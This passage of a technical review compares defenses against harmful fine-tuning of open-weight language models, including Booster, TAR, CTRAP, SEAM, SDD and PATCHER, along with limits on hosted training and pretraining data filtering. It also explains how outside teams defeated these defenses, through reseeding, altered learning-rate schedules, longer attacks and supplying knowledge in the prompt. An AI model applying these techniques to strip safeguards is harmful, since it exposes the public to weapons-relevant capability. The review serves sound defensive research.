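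The main test again used 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful. Booster cut harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3% on Llama2-7B, from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. Task accuracy on Llama2-7B barely changed, from 93.1% to 93.2%. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, Booster raised accuracy from 81.5% to 92.9%. The researchers suspect that plain refusal training had taught the model to refuse harmless questions.

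Booster's gains shrank when the attack or the task changed. With 2,500 examples, 50.9% of the Booster model's answers were harmful, compared with 75.3% without Booster. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, Booster cut the share of harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. It also needs careful tuning. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than having no defense. Nguyen and colleagues later showed that Booster is a special case of the hardening half of Antibody, with λ held constant. Antibody recalculates λ at every step and adds only enough of the penalty to keep flattening the slope.

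### TAR: rehearsing a longer attack

A single imaginary step says little about the hundredth real one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps. The trainer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses knowledge about weapons. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

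1. The trainer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data.
2. A tamper-resistance loss measures how far the attack succeeded.
3. The trainer calculates the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. This shortcut avoids tracing the effect of each original weight through 64 updates.
4. A second loss keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

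The choice of tamper-resistance loss was crucial. When the team tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, which means the attacked model spreads its probability widely over possible next tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the run. For refusals, they used a loss that favors safe answers over harmful ones.

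TAR requires harmful data, ordinary data and varied simulated attacks. It takes a lot of compute because each defensive update can require dozens of attack updates. Training to restrict dangerous knowledge ran for 750 defensive steps.

The team tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The figure for ordinary knowledge is the score on unrelated MMLU questions before any attack.

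| Subject | WMDP, undefended model | WMDP, TAR model after attacks | Ordinary knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The best competing method in biology let attackers recover to 61.3%, so TAR was a large advance on these tests. But TAR lowered the model's scores on ordinary knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a serious loss for a general-purpose product.

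TAR protected refusals much less well than it suppressed knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Suppressing a defined body of knowledge seems to be easier than protecting a general habit of refusing, and refusals are what most customers' fine-tuning runs damage.

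### CTRAP: a trap one step away

Self-destruction methods respond to the worry that a capable model can relearn almost anything. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) hardened one Llama-2-7B model with RepNoise and another with a method that trains the model away from harmful answers, then fine-tuned both on 500 harmful examples. After 400 steps, both models' losses were roughly the same as an undefended model's. The researchers attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which both methods leave intact, and propose making the model lose that ability if it is trained on harmful data.

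CTRAP uses the same imaginary step as Booster but asks for a different result. It defines a collapse loss on ordinary dialogue:

collapse loss(θ) = average of − log p(e | preceding text)

Here e is one fixed token, such as "error". The loss is low when the model predicts e whatever the conversation is about. The full objective is

L_align(θ) + λ · collapse loss(θ − α ∇L_h(θ))

where ∇L_h is the gradient of the harmful loss. The model behaves normally at θ, but a step in the harmful direction should bring it closer to repeating one useless word. The researchers used 5,000 refusals, 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary conversations. Each update involves an alignment gradient, a harmful gradient and a collapse gradient at the shifted weights, so the workload resembles Booster's.

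They attacked Gemma2-9B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B with up to 500 harmful examples, or with customer data that was up to 25% harmful. They report that their method protected the models better than Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise did, and that the models performed well on harmless tasks. Their account of the collapse is confusing because they treat a rising collapse loss as evidence that the model has collapsed, whereas under their own formula a collapsed model has a low collapse loss.

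### SEAM: opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tie the two kinds of learning together without simulating an attack. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM's central term is the cosine of the angle between them:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of −η g_a changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about −η (g_a · g_b). If the cosine is negative, that change is positive, so the step that teaches harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

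SEAM adds two further terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains refusals. In ablations, the hardened model performed close to random guessing even before an attack if the refusal term was left out, and attacks no longer damaged its general ability if the cosine term was left out.

Reducing the cosine requires knowing how the gradients change with the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of second derivatives would have about 49 billion billion entries, so SEAM estimates only the part it needs. It calculates each gradient at the current weights and again at slightly shifted ones, then divides the difference by the size of the shift. The cosine term roughly tripled training time. The data consisted of 4,000 harmful examples, refusals to the same requests written by GPT-4o, and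 4,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca.

On Llama2-7B, hardening lowered the average score on four ability tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. In one experiment, the researchers hardened the model with seven categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven:

| Attack's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
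| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model kept nearly all its ability under the same attacks, so the collapse comes from SEAM rather than from harmful training itself. The attack with the lowest learning rate was the most successful against SEAM. It narrowly met Wang and colleagues' criterion for a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10% with ability still above 30%.

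A customer who accidentally uploads a few harmful examples would not want the model ruined. In a run with 20% harmful data, SEAM behaved like an anchoring defense, holding harmfulness to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, while ability stayed at 50.8%.

### SDD: good answers to the wrong questions

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) pair harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant answers. A request for advice on bullying a child online might get a paragraph about J.K. Rowling. They built 8,000 pairs from public data and used a text-similarity model to replace any answer that was accidentally relevant. The trainer then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the pairs, which requires no change to the training software. Each step computes only one gradient, so SDD takes the least compute to run of these methods.

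In theory, SDD works because harmful fine-tuning makes the model's old answers less probable. If those answers were good general prose, suppressing them should damage the model's ability to write good prose. Chen and colleagues prove only that a loss of ability is possible under certain conditions in a simplified model, and their proof does not show that SDD creates those conditions.

The results were better than the theory. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the ordinary Llama2-7b-chat gave answers with the worst harmfulness grade 80.0% of the time, while the SDD version gave none. The measure counts only the worst grade, so the SDD version may still have given less severe harmful answers. SDD had a smaller effect on the pretrained Llama2-7b, reducing the rate from 43.3% to 18.1%.

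SDD barely changed the chat model's MMLU score, which went from 46.4% to 47.0%. Harmless tuning of the defended model raised the score to 49.1%, while harmful tuning cut it to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model given the same harmful tuning, so it's unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. SEAM's tests suggest that harmful tuning alone usually does little damage.

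The hardened model gives strange, irrelevant replies to harmful requests even when nobody has attacked it. Chen and colleagues also trained a version that refuses first and then gives the irrelevant reply, and its protection was similar.

### Results in other teams' tests

Most of these methods did worse when a competing team tested them. In Booster's main test, RepNoise reduced harmful answers only from 33.7% to 32.1%, and Vaccine reduced them to 28.3%. Booster failed in SDD's tests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 53.3% of the Booster model's answers received the worst grade, compared with 43.3% for a model with no defense. TAR did somewhat better in those tests, with 60.0% compared with 80.0% without it.

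Part of the gap probably comes from the tests. Booster was designed for customer data in which a minority of examples are harmful, whereas SDD's attack used only harmful examples. Huang and colleagues also trained RepNoise through a LoRA adapter on a model that had only been pretrained, while Rosati and colleagues had hardened a finished chat model. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. A vendor or host choosing among these methods would need to test them on its own models, with the settings it offers customers.

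### Hosted tuning and published weights

The papers also assume different attackers. Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP were built for a hosted tuning service, where the company runs the training and the attacker controls only the uploaded data. The Booster and CTRAP experiments used LoRA adapters and a low learning rate of 0.00001. Those results are better evidence of what a vendor or host could achieve with fixed settings than of what an open-weight developer could achieve by publishing a hardened model.

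RepNoise, TAR and SDD are designed for a defender who loses all control once the weights are out, and in SEAM's tests the attacker can choose the learning rate and optimizer. These methods can also protect a hosted service, where the attacker has fewer options and the company can combine them with control of the customer's fine-tuning run. Huang and colleagues penalized changes to important weights during fine-tuning. When the customer's task was grade-school math, this cut the Vaccine model's harmful answers from 69.4% to as little as 42.8%. But at that setting, accuracy on the math problems also fell, from 20.2% to 6.2%.

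The original papers leave it uncertain how well the protection holds up against longer attacks, because the attacks on TAR typically stopped after 500 steps and the standard attack on SEAM stopped after 250.

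## Why hardening wears off, and what a limit on training changes

An attacker who has downloaded a hardened model can train it for as long as they like. Tests of hardening typically limit the attack to a fixed amount of training, so Zloczower and colleagues kept one ordinary attack running and measured the model along the way.

### Six defenses over three epochs

The six defenses were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. The last two train a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights. The team applied each defense separately to four chat models, then attacked the defended models and undefended copies by training LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails.

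Each attack trained on the data three times, taking 3,375 update steps in batches of eight. The team ran each attack at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge scored from 0 to 1 how useful the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts would be to someone making the request. The model also answered 600 multiple-choice questions as a test of general ability.

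Harmfulness rose from start to end in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528. This similarity is stronger evidence that hardening wears off than the count of 72, which includes runs where harmfulness barely rose.

Some other combinations at the highest learning rate turned out differently:

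| Model and defense | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3 with VAA | Peak of 0.363, end at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| Zephyr with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

CTRAP is supposed to ruin a model that learns to comply with harmful requests, but Zephyr with CTRAP became very harmful and lost only about seven points of ability. VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the hardening had already lowered that model's ability score by more than a third.

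The study has several limitations, most of which Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each attack once, with one dataset and one training objective, and lengthened training only by repeating the same 9,000 examples. They did not test any defense that tries to remove harmful information, such as RepNoise. They chose the settings for four of the six defenses partly by using the same ability questions that appear in the results, so those ability scores may be too favorable. VAA on Zephyr might also fail in an attack longer than three epochs.

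They argue that hardening wears off because every defense assumes a limited attack. The training loss covers only a disturbance of a certain size, a short simulated attack, or the link between harmful and ordinary learning near the released weights. Continued training moves the model outside that range. A developer can't solve this just by hardening for longer, because the attacker sees the released model before choosing how long to train.

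### Changing the attack instead of extending it

Some defenses fail even without longer training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked the hardened models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released. They first repeated the original RepNoise attacks with the same code and settings but shuffled the training data. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of five runs made the hardened model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with no hardening.

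TAR had the same problem. For each of three attacks from the original paper, the best of five runs raised the model's score on dangerous biology questions above 60%, close to its score before hardening. In the original paper, one of these attacks had reached about 45% and the other two had failed completely.

The learning-rate schedule also affected whether attacks succeeded. TAR produced very large gradients in the first few steps of an attack, which probably damaged the attacked model before it could learn. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then lowered it over the rest of the run. The loss fell smoothly, and the attack succeeded consistently. They also restored much of what the defenses had suppressed by tuning on unrelated, harmless data, so hardened models may still contain harmful knowledge.

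The developers had disclosed some of this fragility. Rosati and colleagues reported in an appendix that, at a learning rate of 0.00008, RepNoise held for three epochs with one random seed but failed within one epoch with another. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's protection varied when the attacker trained an adapter, the default fine-tuning method at Together AI.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for attacks that work. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defenses, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. An attack counted only if it reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

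The team also applied seven defenses themselves. Across the malicious attacks, Booster and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models tested. Larger models were no safer, and tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the harmfulness of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

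Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that the best defenses survive only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outside teams attack them. The defenses' developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

### Why a few hundred steps might be enough

A defense that withstands several hundred steps of fine-tuning is little use against someone who has the weights, but a hosted tuning service can refuse to run more steps than that. It can also choose the learning rate, schedule and training software, all of which Qi and colleagues changed. Because the provider limits how long an attack can last, a defense that only delays the attacker might be good enough.

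A toy example shows how this could work. Let a single number θ stand for all the model's weights, and let the loss on harmful answers be ½kθ². The attacker wants to bring θ to zero. The constant k sets how sharply the loss curves, and hardening makes it smaller. The gradient is kθ, so with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 1 − 0.1k. The loss depends on θ², which gives:

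loss after n steps = (1 − 0.1k)²ⁿ × starting loss

The table shows how far the harmful loss has fallen at three points in the attack.

| Model and learning rate | 30 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened (k = 1), rate 0.1 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Hardened (k = 0.1), rate 0.1 | 45.3% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Hardened (k = 0.1), rate 1 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

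The attacker needs about 315 steps on the hardened model to match the result of 30 steps on the unhardened one. If the service stops every run at 30 steps, the attacker completes the attack on the unhardened model but gets less than halfway on the hardened one. If it allows 500 steps, hardening makes no practical difference.

The service must also limit the learning rate, because a rate ten times higher exactly cancels the hardening, as the last row shows. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a flatter loss lets an attacker take larger steps without making training unstable. In the toy example, training is stable at any rate below 2/k, so hardening raises the attacker's maximum rate from 2 to 20.

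Paying customers have to learn their tasks within the same limit. Suppose a customer's task has a loss of the same form. If its k is still 1, the customer is nearly finished after 30 steps. If hardening has flattened that loss as well, the customer learns as slowly as the attacker, and any limit that stops the attacker also stops the customer. Hardening therefore has to slow harmful learning much more than ordinary learning.

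A defense called SpecDef, from the same paper by Rosati and colleagues, fails this requirement. It greatly stretches a few of the model's weight matrices and adds layers that keep the outputs the same. Almost any attempt to tune the model then makes the training break down. Someone with the weights can undo this by adding more layers and spreading the stretching across them. A customer of a hosted service usually couldn't do that, but SpecDef would also stop customers with harmless data from tuning the model.

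Unlike the example, real models have billions of weights, their curvature changes during training, and common optimizers such as AdamW partly compensate for small gradients. The example shows only that a delay can become useful protection when training is limited. Whether it does in practice depends on how much current defenses slow an attack at settings customers can use.

### Tests with smaller budgets

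Rosati and colleagues measured how the learning rate affects the number of steps a successful attack takes. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dangerous biology and counted the steps until each version scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Learning rate | No defense | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 steps | Only 46.8% after 510 steps | Only 30.7% after 510 steps |
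| 0.000005 | 30 steps | 40 steps | 126 steps |
| 0.00001 | 20 steps | 30 steps | 66 steps |
| 0.00003 | 10 steps | 33 steps | 66 steps |

At the lowest rate, TAR's score barely moved from its starting point of 29.0%. TAR would therefore protect a service that enforced that rate, at least for this kind of knowledge. But Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn anything at rates below 0.000001, so few customers would find the service useful. At five times that rate, TAR's protection lasted only 126 steps. Part of that delay may be due to TAR's lower starting score, since the undefended model began at 48.2%.

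Hossain and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a hosted service. They weakened their LoRA attack to at most 64 steps on data with 2% harmful examples, and tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it. They then searched again for the best attack on each hardened model. Booster reduced harmfulness after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, every hardened model scored at least 0.82.

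These results are the most direct evidence for a training limit, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the limit itself. The weakened attack had fewer steps and a much smaller share of harmful data. A provider can cap the number of steps, but it can keep harmful data to 2% only if its filters work.

A provider that knows its own limit can also harden the model against attacks of about that length. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER that makes longer rehearsals affordable. The trainer simulates a harmful run of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The next 1,000 steps train the model to refuse both with and without that change, by minimizing

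½ L_s(θ + δ) + ½ L_s(θ)

where L_s is the loss on refusals, as before. The trainer then simulates a new attack and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. TAR, by contrast, needs a new simulated attack for every defensive step.

The paper also derives an approximate upper bound on the error in the defender's gradient. The error is the relative gap between the gradient the trainer uses and the one that would best prepare the model for the real attack:

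error ≤ η [ M₋ T_real + M₊ G (T_real − T_rehearsed) ]

Here η is the learning rate, T_real and T_rehearsed are the numbers of steps in the real and rehearsed attacks, and M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe the shapes of the losses. A service that limits the number of steps can rehearse an attack of the largest possible T_real, which removes the second term. A cap on the learning rate shrinks the rest. The bound leaves out smaller terms and assumes that the real attack uses the same data as the rehearsal, so it can't guarantee safety.

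In the main test, an attacker updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 grade-school math problems. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 18.2% against PATCHER and 56.0% against ordinary safety training. PATCHER did not reduce accuracy on the math problems. Simulating only 50 steps gave little protection, which fits the theory.

PATCHER's protection was much weaker against harmful examples from an unfamiliar source. Attacks using them succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% against ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the customer's dataset grew. Even so, PATCHER's results are the best evidence that a hardened model can learn a customer's task and resist an attack in the same run, though most of them come from a model with only 1.5 billion weights.

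### Whether ordinary customers fit under the limit

The results from Zloczower and colleagues are a serious problem for this approach. In most of their defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. A limit of one epoch would therefore come too late for most of the defenses they tested, and a much lower limit might stop customers from finishing ordinary jobs.

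A customer with 1,000 examples who trains for three epochs in batches of eight needs 375 steps, which is around the several hundred steps that the best defenses have survived in outside tests. A customer with 9,000 examples and the same settings needs 3,375 steps, as many as the attack in the experiment, so a limit on steps can't distinguish this customer from the attacker.

The experiment may overstate how much training an attacker needs. The learning rate climbed from zero over the first 337 steps, so early in each run it was lower than a short attack would use. Zloczower and colleagues point out that their early measurements don't show the minimum training needed to break a model.

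However, their attack used only harmful examples. An attacker who has to get a file past a service's filters might hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, so each permitted training step would include fewer harmful examples. Booster's original tests, where 10% of the customer's data was harmful, suggest that a limit can allow useful training while still protecting the model. The model learned to classify sentiment from 1,000 examples while staying mostly safe, but its protection was much weaker with 2,500.

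A limit therefore seems most practical for short, simple jobs, such as teaching a model a format or a classification task. Customers who want to teach a model a lot of new material would need exceptions, and the provider would have to rely on other checks for those customers. A limit without hardening would give little protection, since ten harmful examples and five update steps were enough to undo Llama-2's safety training in 2023.

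### Using the limit on someone else's model

A host could apply the same limit to an open-weight model that its developer had hardened. The host controls the training run, so it can cap the steps and the learning rate without the developer's help. It would have to stop customers from choosing some settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

The host would also need to know how much training the model can withstand, which developers seldom publish. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. A host can run its own tests by attacking each model with the harshest fine-tuning settings it plans to allow.

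Those tests should measure the model throughout the run. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) note that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. *TamperTest* multiplies a safety score by an ability score at regular intervals and sums the results over 500 steps. TAR came last of 11 models on this measure because it lost most of its general ability, although it kept dangerous knowledge suppressed. A host could also use the full curve to decide where to set the limit.

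A limit on each single job would be easy to get around. Qi and colleagues broke both defenses partly by repeating the same attack with different random seeds, and a customer could do the same by submitting one file five times. If a service lets customers continue training a model they have already tuned, it also has to count the steps from earlier runs toward the limit.

Keeping the weights private makes a larger difference. Customers of a closed-model vendor can't continue an attack elsewhere, but anyone can download a hardened open-weight model and train it without a limit. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Private weights also matter for defenses that add a protective part to the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), for example, inserts an extra layer after the model's last layer and assumes that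 an attacker can't easily remove it. That is reasonable while a service keeps the weights, but much less reasonable once customers can download them.

A host's limit would still prevent some attacks from running on its own machines. It could also protect customers who damage a model's safety by accident, since they have no reason to split up their jobs or move to another service. Qi and colleagues say that defenses against such accidents can be useful even if they don't stop a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues tested a defense called CRL, which alters how a model represents harmful text internally. It made almost no difference to malicious attacks, but after tuning on harmless data, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

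## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Hardening leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in its weights, so a long enough fine-tuning run can bring it back into use. The company that pretrains the model can instead remove the relevant texts from the pretraining corpus, so that the model never learns what they contain.

Suppose a customer wants instructions for making a virus more infectious. A safety-trained model that was pretrained on the relevant papers may be able to provide them but has been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of obedient responses can undo that, even if none of them mentions a virus. The same ten examples would make a model pretrained without those papers comply just as readily, but its answer would be guesswork. The customer would have to supply the missing biology, either as training data or in the prompt.

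### How Deep Ignorance filtered its corpus

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by pretraining several models from scratch, some on a corpus without biology that might help someone build a weapon. They evaluated the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the test that TAR's developers also used.

The filter had two stages, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that co-led the project. The first stage used a list of about 6,000 terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the corpus. The second stage used a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, to select which of the rest to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs and added less than 1% to the computation needed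 for training.

The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which were 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the smaller, more specialized corpus for the last phase of pretraining. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way but used the classifier on the last-phase corpus, removing only 4.96% of it. The filtered models and an unfiltered model for comparison each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

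### What the filtered models withstood

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

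The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list. Each attack went through the documents twice, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 update steps, and took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over such methods.

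A second experiment separates missing knowledge from suppressed behavior more clearly. The team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with no dangerous biology in it. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the models that used it must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change.

Filtering had no apparent effect on unrelated abilities, which the team measured with MMLU questions outside biology and with tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But the models were fairly weak and had no instruction training, so the experiments don't show how filtering would affect the abilities of a leading commercial model.

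O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights could train longer, but they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a set of truly dangerous documents might require rarer expertise. The result looks better for a hosted service, because ten thousand steps is far more than most customers need, and a file with hundreds of millions of tokens of virology is much easier to notice than ten short examples about obedience.

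### Answers supplied in the prompt

Filtering fails when the attacker gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on scientific abstracts and tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models performed well when they had the abstract. An attacker with a search tool could exploit this, although the team points out that a person who can find the right paper may need little help from the model.

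Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than filtering alone. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

The researchers also tried to misinform the models, rather than just keep them ignorant, by adding false biology to the last phase of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

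### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding such text. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a written set of rules worked best on synthetic documents, but it was too expensive for a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. When the researchers used Claude to double-check the small model's choices, the resulting filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge. A filter's score on synthetic documents thus did not reliably predict its effect on real ones.

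The chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge, including ordinary chemistry and biology. This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* provides, because the unfiltered model knew little of the material to begin with and Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

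### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

A filter has to find nearly all the dangerous text, but in practice filters miss some of it and also flag harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier could catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The paper's own method, developed in Anthropic's fellowship program, keeps the dangerous text in the corpus but is meant to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after pretraining.

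The method, selective gradient masking, treats each document according to its label:

| Document | Weights the model uses | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled dangerous | All | Removable only |
| Labeled ordinary | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The method in the last row tolerates some labeling mistakes. Once the removable weights have specialized in a subject, further text on that subject mostly updates them, even without a label. The team tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens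 in the training data.

The researchers then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia with the biology content removed. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining | 13 million |
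| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million |

The whole corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the attacker had to supply about two-thirds of that amount. Undoing RMU took far less data because most of the knowledge was still in the model. The method required about 5% to 6% more computation. But the models were tiny, and Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the information is supplied in the prompt.

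### Tests at larger scale

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. In simplified notation:

layer output = core(h) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the core only some of the time. After training, the developer can switch any combination of modules on or off.

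The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module turned off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on a filtered corpus. The modules outperformed filtering when half the labels were missing. In that case, the model predicted text on removed subjects only about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

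Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the excluded subjects but stayed close on the rest. GRAM followed the same pattern. This is encouraging because a defense that weakened with scale would be little use to leading developers. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens at every size, which is a smaller fraction of the training data for larger models, and the two largest sizes had only one run each. The team also did not test whether later instruction training would spread the knowledge back into the core.

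### Moving knowledge after pretraining

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the rule that only the company that pretrains a model can do this. Its method starts from finished open-weight mixture-of-experts models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

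Their method, REX, works in four steps:

1. The trainer finds the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text uses most compared with ordinary text, copies them, and weakens the originals.
2. Further training lets dangerous text update only the copies and ordinary text only the original experts, while the router learns to send dangerous text to the copies.
3. The trainer removes the copies.
4. A light round of RMU suppresses the dangerous knowledge that remains.

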